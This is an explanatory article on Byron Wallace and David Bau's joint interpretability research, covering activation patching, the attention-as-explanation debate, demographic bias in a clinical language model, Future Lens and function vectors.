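# Byron Wallace and David Bau's joint research on the internals of language models

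## The collaboration and its main method, activation patching

Byron Wallace and David Bau are computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston. Since 2023 they have published together on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between input and output. They study large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In most of their joint papers, they investigate where a given piece of information sits inside such a model and whether changing it there changes what the model writes.

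Wallace came to the subject from medical text. He earned his doctorate at Tufts University in 2012 and worked at Brown University and the University of Texas at Austin before Northeastern, according to a speaker's notice for CHIP's *BCH AI and Machine Learning Working Group Journal Club*, and his applied research centers on health. Bau was a software engineer for some twenty years, mainly at Microsoft and Google. He then took a doctorate at MIT in 2021, with a thesis on dissecting neural networks, and joined Northeastern in 2022. Bau's curriculum vitae lists seven papers with Wallace:

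- 2023: *Future Lens*, on reading later words out of a single internal vector.
- 2024: *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), which reached the ICLR conference the year after its first posting, on how a model carries a task that it picks up from examples; *Token Erasure*, on how a model assembles words from fragments; and a workshop paper, *Inducing Induction in Llama via Linear Probe Interventions*.
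- 2025: *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), on software and computing for this kind of research; *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, on how models copy text; and *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), on patient gender and race.

That list leaves out an eighth paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), which builds on the work on copying. Bau's doctoral students are first authors on *Future Lens*, *Function Vectors*, *Token Erasure* and *The Dual-Route Model*, so the claims in those papers belong to teams and not to Wallace alone.

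### The quarrel over attention weights

Wallace doubted easy explanations before the collaboration began. In the late 2010s, many language-processing networks contained an attention mechanism, a component that gives each input word a weight and passes the weighted average of the words' vectors to the rest of the network. When the words are colored by weight, the darkest ones seem to be the reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in two ways in *Attention is not Explanation*. They concede in a footnote that one of them had presented attention as interpretable a few years earlier.

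The first test compared how attention weights rank the words in a text with how other measures of importance do, such as how sensitive the output is to each word or how much deleting the word changes it. If attention weights show which words mattered, the rankings should roughly agree. For networks that read a text in sequence, the agreement was weak. The average correlation with the sensitivity measure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.37 on movie reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. It rose to around 0.65 for a much simpler network that processes each word on its own. Jain and Wallace suspected that sequential reading caused the weak agreement, because the vector at one word already contains traces of the other words, so a weight on that vector doesn't apply to that word alone.

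In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative movie review, the largest weight was on "waste." They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the network's score stayed at 0.01, still strongly negative. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. Alternative weights that barely changed the output were easy to find on most of their datasets. The main exception was a set of hospital notes on diabetic patients, where a few telltale words determine the classification, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

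Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but disputed the second. They argued that a network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its others, and that Jain and Wallace had ignored this by choosing new weights separately for each text. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They therefore trained whole rival networks to give the same predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the rivals' weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and they mostly worked poorly when given to a simpler classifier. On movie reviews, that classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with a rival's. Wiegreffe and Pinter still agreed that people should be cautious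 about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Their position was close to that of Jain and Wallace, who had listed as limitations that the substitute weights might be unlikely ones for the network and that several explanations might be plausible at once.

Both papers studied how much attention falls on each word, but not what content the attention mechanism then passes along. Todd and colleagues cite the debate as a motive for studying that content, which they try to capture with function vectors.

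### Inside a transformer

The joint papers study transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a rare word such as "sarcoidosis" enters as several pieces. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the hidden state, and a stack of layers updates it one after another. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

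$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

The first term is the hidden state from the layer below. The term $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position independently. Each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head, which brings in information from earlier positions. The networks in the 2019 dispute had a single attention mechanism near the output. By contrast, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

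Each layer only adds to the hidden state, which is therefore a running total, so researchers can study any single contribution as a separate vector. After the last layer, a decoding step turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers sometimes apply the same step to a vector from the middle of the model to see which tokens come out as most probable, a technique called the logit lens.

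### Probing and patching

A linear probe is another way of reading a hidden state. The researcher collects hidden states from many texts, labels each one with some property (the patient's gender, say) and trains a simple linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier does well on new texts, the information can be recovered from the hidden state, but it may still have no effect on the model's output.

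Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. The researcher saves the vector from one run of the model, substitutes it for the corresponding vector in a second run, and lets that run continue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example with two prompts. The first is an unfinished sentence that stops just before naming the city where the Colosseum is located, and the second is the same sentence about the Louvre. They save the hidden state at the last token of "Colosseum" after an early layer and write it over the hidden state at the last token of "Louvre." The model then completes the second prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris." Since the prompt's words have not changed, the difference must come from the substituted vector.

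Activation patching resembles the second test of Jain and Wallace, but the replacement is a vector that the model itself computed on a real text, rather than one that an outside procedure made up. This improvement bears on Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection.

Experiments of this kind need code that can access the internals of a running model and, for large models, more memory than most research groups own. Researchers can write this code with NNsight, a free Python library. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), supported by a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, runs the same code on large shared models on remote hardware. Bau's curriculum vitae, which includes work from 2026, lists him as NDIF's current director.

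### Patient gender in a model that writes case histories

The clinical study by Ahsan and colleagues is the clearest example of patching in the joint work. It builds on an earlier finding that GPT-4, when asked for a short case history of a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, wrote about a woman 97% of the time, while about 66% of real patients are women. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4's internals, so the team studied OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each disease, they ran ten prompts a hundred times each. OLMo's patients were female in 94% of multiple sclerosis cases and 98% of sarcoidosis cases, compared with about 76% and 64% of US patients.

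To find where the model holds this information, they ran OLMo on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the output of the MLP layer at the token "Male," for each layer in turn. They then put that output into a run on the case-history prompt, at the same layer, trying one token position after another. For each combination they computed a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

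Here $p$ is the probability of "Male" as the patient's gender before the patch and $p_*$ the probability after it. The score is the share of the possible increase that the patch achieved. A rise from 0.06 to 0.53, for instance, is half the possible increase and scores 0.5. Averaged over six diseases that OLMo associates mostly with female patients, the effect was strongest at layer 18, at the last token of the disease name. For rheumatoid arthritis and sarcoidosis, patching an earlier token of the name worked better, perhaps because the model recognizes the disease before the name is complete, which would connect this result to the work on token erasure.

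The team then generated a thousand case histories per disease with the patch in place. The patch did not work at its original strength, but when they multiplied the vector by two or more, every generated patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis was male. In their sample case, Ms. Sarah Johnson, 42, becomes Mr. John Smith, 45, with much the same medical history. Patching hardly reduced fluency, judging by a test with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which the patched texts were about as predictable as the unpatched ones.

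The plain vector failed even though OLMo itself computes it on reading "Male." Swapping it in should have been enough if the model normally settled a patient's gender only in the layer-18 MLP output at the disease name. But the hidden state still holds everything that earlier layers added, later layers still add to it, and attention heads can still draw on other positions. Most likely, some of these also favor a female patient and the doubled vector overrides them. If so, layer 18 is a good place to control the patient's gender, but it is less clear that the model normally decides it there. Doubling the vector also brings back a form of Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint, since the model did not produce the doubled vector in the first run.

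One result in the paper's appendix complicates this. OLMo makes only 8% of its colon cancer patients female. When the team patched the MLP output from a prompt about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, into the colon cancer prompt, the share rose to 96% without scaling. The model's default was about as lopsided here as for multiple sclerosis, so the strength of the default cannot fully explain when scaling is needed. It may matter that the vector came from a prompt identical except for the disease, though one disease is too little evidence to settle this. The vector for "prostate" also came from a matching prompt, yet the team reports complete success there only after scaling.

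The prostate vector also worked on sentences unrelated to medicine. The team gave OLMo openings such as "The nurse was fired because" and kept the 46 that it continued with a female pronoun. They used 20 of these to choose a scaling factor of five. With that factor, the patch switched the pronoun in 25 of the other 26, and a factor of seven switched the last one. So the vector seems to represent maleness in some general way, not just a fact about prostate cancer.

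### Race, and the risk of depression

Race gave weaker and less regular results. OLMo wrote 74% of its hepatitis B patients as Asian and 69% of its sarcoidosis patients as Black, against about 21% and 38% in US studies. The rewrite scores pointed to two regions, one around layer 4 and one around layers 18 to 20. Patching a single layer generally moved the numbers less than it had for gender, and patching several neighboring layers at once often helped, from which Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about race is more dispersed. The detailed figures are rather erratic, though. For hepatitis B, with no scaling, these are the shares of patients who came out with the intended race:

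| Intended race | Layer 4 alone | Layers 3–5 | Layer 19 alone | Layers 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72% | 8% | 18% | 45% |
| White | 13% | 48% | 17% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 98% | 20% | 1% | 98% |

Dispersal would explain why patching three layers works better than patching one, but not why adding layers 3 and 5 to layer 4 cuts the Hispanic share from 98% to 20%. The patches evidently interact in ways the study does not explain.

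The next experiment used real hospital notes instead of invented patients. The team took summaries of 1,000 hospital stays by women with anxiety, left out any that mentioned depression, and replaced words such as "she" and "female" with "patient." They then patched in a gender and asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression. This time they patched the whole hidden state instead of the MLP output, at the last token of the prompt, and doubled it. For race they did the same with "The patient is Black" and "The patient is White." They counted a yes as 1 and a no as 0, subtracted one group's answer from the other's, and averaged the differences over all the notes.

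Averaged over four wordings of the question, the model answered yes more often for women than for men by 3.50 percentage points, with a spread of 2.2, and more often for Black patients than for white patients by 8.25 points, with a spread of 5.8. When the team stated the patient's gender or race in the prompt, the gaps were 3.6 and 4.3 points. The spread is too wide for the two race figures to show that patching uncovers a bias that explicit prompts conceal. The explicit figure of 4.3 lies well within that spread and comes from a single wording. The race patch was also less reliable than the gender patch. When asked for the patient's race, the model named the intended one in a little under 80% of cases, compared with about 95% for gender.

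Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, and the study also cites research on racial disparities. A gap in the model's answers shows that they depend on the demographic label, but it does not by itself show which answers are wrong.

Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge their study's main limits: they used one model, did little to vary the prompts, and treated gender as binary. They also tested whether gender and race affect how high the model ranks the correct diagnosis, but used only one case for each comparison.

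### What came after, and what Wallace makes of it

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied race again, this time without Bau, using different models (two sizes of Google's Gemma 2) and a different tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a large number of features, few of them active at once. The study used both of the approaches described above. First, a probe on these features identified the one that best predicted whether a hospital note concerned a Black patient, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature responded to "African American," but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

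Ahsan and Wallace then turned the feature up and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. This contrast is more informative than the size of the increases, which partly reflects tuning, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the intervention by weighing yes answers against loss of fluency. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race.

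Removing the bias was harder than exposing it. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black before any intervention. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced that to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. The method was less successful on more realistic clinical tasks, and Ahsan and Wallace leave open whether it works better than careful prompting there.

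Wallace is about as guarded when he writes alone. In the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?*, he writes that the new methods promise to make models more transparent, but that it is unclear how far they yield insights one can act on in realistic, specialized tasks. The theme of his spring 2026 seminar at Northeastern University, *Actionable Interpretability*, was "how can we make interpretability methods useful in practice?" The class moved from probing to patching in its second meeting and later spent a whole session on papers about how interpretability methods, including patching, can produce illusions.

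Wallace also co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) with eleven others, including Sarah Wiegreffe, who had written the reply to him in 2019. They want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. They still see a place for exploratory studies, but they think a method meant for use should beat simple alternatives, such as prompting, on realistic tasks. They list the need for specialized libraries as one of the obstacles for outsiders and cite NNsight as one of two examples.

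## Future Lens: reading later tokens from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, the first of the joint papers, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model's hidden state at the end of a text holds information about tokens after the next one. The state might hold little beyond what the model needs to predict the next token, because training scores each prediction only against that token.

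Future Lens calls the last position in the text T and numbers the predictions from zero. N = 0 is the next token, at position T+1, which every language model already predicts. N = 1 is the token at T+2, and the experiments go up to N = 3. In one example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City," so "New" is N = 0, "York" is N = 1 and "City" is N = 2. The paper tests whether "York" can be recovered from the hidden state at "in," before the model has written "New."

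### Four ways to read a hidden state

The two simplest methods are linear maps, which multiply the hidden state by a trained matrix. One map turns the hidden state at "in" into a score for each of GPT-J's 50,400 tokens, and "York" should score highest. The other estimates the hidden state that the last layer will produce one position later, once "New" is in the text, and GPT-J's own decoding step then turns that estimate into "York." Pal and colleagues trained separate maps for each layer and each N.

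The other two methods use activation patching. Pal and colleagues saved the hidden state at "in" after some layer. They then ran GPT-J on a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and replaced the hidden state at its last token, after the same layer, with the saved one. The test is whether GPT-J then continues with "New York City," which nothing in the generic prompt suggests. They tried four fixed prompts of this kind.

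A fixed prompt can fail simply because it is the wrong prompt. The last method therefore replaces its words with a soft prompt of ten trained vectors, a different ten for each layer. Training leaves GPT-J's weights alone and adjusts only these vectors, so as to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat{y}_{M+N};\; y_{T+N}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. Here $y_{T+N}$ is GPT-J's prediction after the original text and the first N tokens of its continuation, and $\hat{y}_{M+N}$ is its prediction after the soft prompt (of length M = 10) with the transplanted vector, followed by the same N tokens. For the main results, Pal and colleagues trained the soft prompt only for N = 1, and it also worked surprisingly well at the other distances.

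### Results in GPT-J

The texts came from the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset. Pal and colleagues trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions and the soft prompts on 10,000 of these, and tested on another 1,000. A readout counts as accurate when its top token matches GPT-J's, even if the original text has a different token.

At N = 1 the soft prompt was right more than 48% of the time. A bigram model, which predicts a token from counts of word pairs, reached 20.1%. Accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle of GPT-J's 28 layers, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked at the last one. At layer 14, where the soft prompt did best, the four methods compare as follows for N = 1, with the test positions divided by the length of the last token in the text:

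| Method | Receives the true token at N = 0? | Under 4 characters | 4 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary | No | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| Linear map to future hidden state | No | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Fixed prompt | Yes | 21.8% | 18.0% |
| Soft prompt | Yes | 46.9% | 52.1% |

The soft prompt's accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest that a user can generally trust the readout when the model is confident. They also found that the result didn't come mainly from names such as "New York City," which a model might store as a unit. Accuracy on multi-token named entities was 44%, 42% and 37% for N = 1, 2 and 3, about the same as elsewhere or slightly lower.

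They used the soft prompt to build a visualization, also called Future Lens. It is a grid with a column for each token of the user's text and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the four tokens read from that hidden state, and darker cells mark higher confidence. For "Marty McFly from," the early layers at "from" give places such as Oklahoma. Starting around layer 6, "book" and "movie" appear beside the places, and layer 25 gives "Back to the Future." The last layer gives only "Back future," which fits the finding that later tokens are harder to read near the end of the model.

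### What the accuracy figures leave open

The soft prompt's lead over the linear maps depends partly on the extra tokens it receives. In the test for N = 1, the second run contains the transplanted vector followed by the true token "New," so GPT-J only has to predict "York." For N = 2, it gets "New York" and has to predict "City." The linear maps must predict "York" from the hidden state at "in" alone. Because the two methods perform different tasks, the gap between about 25% and about 50% doesn't measure how much better the soft prompt decodes.

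The bigram model partly controls for this. Pal and colleagues do not specify which token it starts from. If it starts from the true token at N = 0, it shows how well a predictor can do from "New" alone, and most of the rise from 20.1% to 48% must come from the hidden state, because the soft prompt is the same for every text. N = 2 and N = 3, where the help is larger, have no such baseline. A better control would keep the soft prompt and the true tokens but transplant a hidden state from an unrelated text.

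The sampling also probably makes the 48% figure too high for ordinary text. All training and testing positions came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and such passages are probably easier to continue than average.

Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J, a limitation they acknowledge. Later work has found similar information in other models, but only about tokens a short distance ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on general text in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

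### Reading a vector or computing from it

Wallace later studied the use of one model run to interpret another, as last author of a paper without Bau. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) covers methods in which a language model describes hidden states in words. One is Patchscopes, a general method for transplanting hidden states into prompts, which Li and colleagues regard as including Future Lens as a special case. They asked whether the descriptions contain anything that one couldn't get from the input text.

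On a common test of facts such as a country's currency, a Llama model given only the text and the question was right 64% of the time. A readout trained for the purpose also reached 64%, and Patchscopes reached 38%. Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people in an invented world. Neither readout recovered any of these facts. When only the decoding model had learned about the invented people, the readouts still gave answers that matched the invented facts 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these matches must be guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the readouts also seem to have drawn on the decoder's own knowledge.

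That leak is not much of a problem for Future Lens. GPT-J is both the model under study and the decoder, so the two have the same knowledge, and anyone can check the readout by letting GPT-J continue the text. The worry about the input still applies. A vector saved at layer 14 passes through another 14 layers in the second run, and GPT-J can use the vector again when processing each added token. If the vector contains only a trace of "Madison Square Garden" and the fact that a location comes next, GPT-J may compute "York" during the second run. The soft prompt's score shows that the hidden state holds enough for GPT-J to compute later tokens, but not that GPT-J had already computed them. The linear maps skip those later layers, so their 25% is weaker but cleaner evidence of what GPT-J had already computed.

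Low scores are ambiguous too, because a transplanted vector can push the model into a state unlike those that occur in training, and information gets lost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out this problem, which may be why the fixed prompts did no better than the bigram model. The survey also describes a newer readout that needs no prompt, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues. It estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the last layer at the same and later positions, averages this over many texts, and decodes the result. But it works mainly with single tokens, so a phrase like "Back to the Future" would not appear as a whole.

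### Why later tokens are readable

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) propose two explanations for the *Future Lens* result. Under "pre-caching," the model computes things at one position that are no use there but will help later. Under "breadcrumbs," it computes only what helps with the next token, which also happens to help later. On the breadcrumbs account, "York" is readable at "in" because whatever makes "New" likely there also makes "York" likely after "New."

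Training can reward both. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position j and $\theta_i$ stands for the model's weights as used at position i, the gradient that drives training is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, and those with j > i encourage computation at position i that helps later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it became.

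On an artificial task designed to require preparation, ordinary models scored almost perfectly, while myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero, so transformers can learn to prepare. On natural text, however, a small GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. The myopic model kept nearly all the benefit of context without deliberate preparation, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues started from Pythia models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from having to undo that training.

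In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) tested directly whether pre-caching explains look-ahead in Google's Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder to remove one feature at a time and see whether it mattered more for the next token or for later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead. At every distance tested, the maps relied less on the features that matter more for later tokens, the opposite of what we would expect if pre-caching explained look-ahead. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, though it comes from one model and only from linear readouts. Pre-caching did matter in their tiny models trained on children's stories, which had an error of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without.

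For faster text generation, it doesn't matter why a hidden state carries information about later tokens. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) cites *Future Lens* as a reason to expect that a model can propose several tokens at once.

### Evidence of planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that Pal and colleagues never called their result planning, and argue that it would not be enough to show planning. A model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has very predictable later tokens, but it has no need to plan. To count as planning, an internal representation of the future word must cause the model to write both that word and a lead-up that suits it. Hanna and Ameisen took this standard from 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to rhyme with "grab it," Haiku formed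 a representation of "rabbit" before starting the line, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

Open models do this less. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger Qwen-3 models toward a different rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, the models produced it about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not suit the new rhyme any better. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest model they tested from each of three families. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of cases, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the replacement had almost no effect, because these models kept relying on the rhyme word itself and hardly used the information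 at the line break.

To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs to plan only one word ahead. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained the *Future Lens* map in three small models to predict a future hidden state from the one just before the model writes the article. The word after the article was among the map's top five guesses about 90% of the time. Kim and Lee then took the direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from other words, ran it backward through the map, and shifted the hidden state along the result. At the best layers, this flipped 84% to 90% of the articles. They conclude that the models predict the word and choose the article to match.

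The effect may have a simpler explanation. It was strongest in late layers, where the hidden state probably already contains the article. An upcoming "an" strongly suggests that a vowel follows, so the map may have learned partly from the article, and the shift may have changed the article without any forecast.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a related alternative in Qwen-3. Given "Someone who handles financial records is," the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant" and writes "an." To check whether those features directly raise the probability of "an," they strengthened them while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate steps. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had such features but often wrote "a."

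## Function vectors: how attention heads carry a task

A language model that reads "hot, cold; big, small; clean" will usually continue with "dirty." The model picks up the task from the examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Todd and colleagues asked whether a single vector inside the model represents the task, so that adding it would make the model produce antonyms even without examples in the prompt.

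As a simple first attempt, they ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts, averaged its hidden states at the last token after layer 12, and added the average to the hidden state in a prompt with a new word and no examples. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last token.

### Extracting the vector

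The search uses activation patching on one head at a time. For antonyms it has three steps:

1. Run GPT-J on 100 prompts that each contain ten correct antonym pairs and a new word. Record every head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Write 25 prompts with shuffled answers, so that "hot" may come with "small." These examples no longer demonstrate a task, and GPT-J gets the new word right less often.
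3. Run GPT-J on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right antonym rises.

The rise on one prompt is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$, and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on correct prompts for task $t$. For instance, if patching a head raised the probability of "dirty" from 0.20 to 0.24, the head's effect would be 0.04. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effects over prompts and over 18 tasks, then ranked GPT-J's 448 heads by their averages. The top head had an average effect of only about 0.05, so the task information does not come from one head alone.

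The function vector for task t is the sum of the average outputs of the top heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

For GPT-J, the set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the top ten heads and is the same for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and capital cities differ only in the averages. These heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. For Llama 2 70B, the team used the top 100 heads.

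### What the vector can trigger

In the main tests, Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Bare, with function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |
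| Ten shuffled examples | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| Ten shuffled examples, with function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks, bare prompts with the vector reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

These accuracies cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. A score of 57.5% therefore means that GPT-J, given the vector, answers 57.5% of those queries rather than of all queries. GPT-J's results were almost the same without this filter. An answer of several tokens counted as correct if its first token was right.

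Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt that introduces a word and ends with "means," GPT-J produced the word's antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. In one sample, the narrator looks up "marriage" in a dictionary and finds that it means "divorce." The translation vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word. Some combinations of prompt and vector were much less effective. With the prompt "When I think of x, I usually," the past-tense vector succeeded only 16.1% of the time.

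These tests show that GPT-J responds to the vector in natural text. Todd and colleagues conclude that the model uses a similar task representation when it writes natural text. That conclusion goes further than the tests do, because GPT-J might never produce such a vector there by itself.

### Does the vector just favor certain words?

A vector could be right fairly often by raising the scores of all capital cities. Decoding gives this idea some support. When Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to the capital-city vector, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The antonym vector produced words such as "lesser," "counterpart" and "negate," while the translation vector produced nonsense.

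To test the idea, they built new vectors that decode to the same probabilities as the original over its top 100 tokens. The rebuilt vector scored 4.8% on antonyms, against 48.2% for the original. It scored 58.1% on capital cities, against 83.2%, so favoring the right kind of word may account for a good part of the effect on that task. They also rebuilt the vectors to match all of the roughly 50,000 tokens, which raised the antonym score to 39.6%. This result is less informative, because a GPT-J hidden state has only about 4,000 numbers, and matching 50,000 probabilities comes close to copying the original vector.

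The words that the vector promotes in use are better evidence. With "South Africa" as the query, the capital-city vector raised the log probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7, which made it about a hundred times as likely. It raised "London" by only 1.3, which made it about four times as likely. The effect depends on the query, so a fixed list of favored words can't explain it.

The vector also cannot be a fixed step from one word's vector to another's, an idea from older work on word vectors, because each word in a pair of antonyms is the antonym of the other. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave "small," and adding v to the vector for "small" gave "big," then 2v would have to be zero.

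Finally, the vector loses its effect when added at a late layer. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy dropped sharply when the team added it after layer 48 of 80. Most likely, the vector triggers the task and the middle layers then have to carry it out. If the vector only raised the scores of certain words, it should also work near the end, since the hidden state is a running total.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

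Todd and colleagues also tried to make vectors for new tasks by arithmetic. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France." First-Copy should give "Italy," First-Capital "Rome" and Last-Copy "France." They combined the function vectors for these three tasks into one that should give "Paris":

$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

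If the model represents which word to pick separately from what to do with it, subtracting First-Copy should remove "pick the first word" and leave "give the capital." The same recipe should work for translating the last word of a list. For this experiment the team counted all queries, not just those the model gets right with examples:

| Model and task | Ten examples | Vector extracted directly | Combined vector |
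|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, Last-Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B, Last-Capital | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B, Last-Capital | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-J, Last-English-French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Llama 2 13B, Last-English-French | 75% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B, Last-English-French | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In GPT-J, the combined vector beat the directly extracted one on seven of eight list tasks and beat prompting with ten examples on three. Llama 2 13B is much better than GPT-J at Last-Capital when given examples, but its combined vector did only half as well on that task as the directly extracted one. The combined vector failed at translation in all three models. In Llama 2 70B, even the directly extracted vector reached only 13%, so combining the vectors isn't the only problem. These ten or hundred heads evidently don't carry everything the model needs for the task.

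### Does the model use the vector?

These results show that the vector can trigger a task, but not that the model relies on the vector when it works from examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), working at the same time as Todd and colleagues, came closer to testing this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They took the whole hidden state after a middle layer, at the last token of a prompt containing examples. To keep the query out of this "task vector," they ended the prompt with an unrelated dummy word. They then put the task vector in place of the hidden state at the last token of a prompt without examples. Across 18 tasks and several models, including GPT-J, this kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reach with examples. Prompts without examples reached 10% to 20% on their own.

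In Todd and colleagues' own comparison, averaged hidden states scored far worse, at 9.5% on bare prompts. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Hendel and colleagues replaced the old hidden state and picked the best layer, while Todd and colleagues added the averaged state to the old one at a fixed layer. So getting a vector that works may not require singling out heads.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the prompt conflict. In one test, the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense, while the task vector came from examples that turned verbs into their "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Its later layers could still attend to the past-tense examples but evidently made little use of them. This suggests that by the middle layers the last token already carries the information about the task that the later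 layers use.

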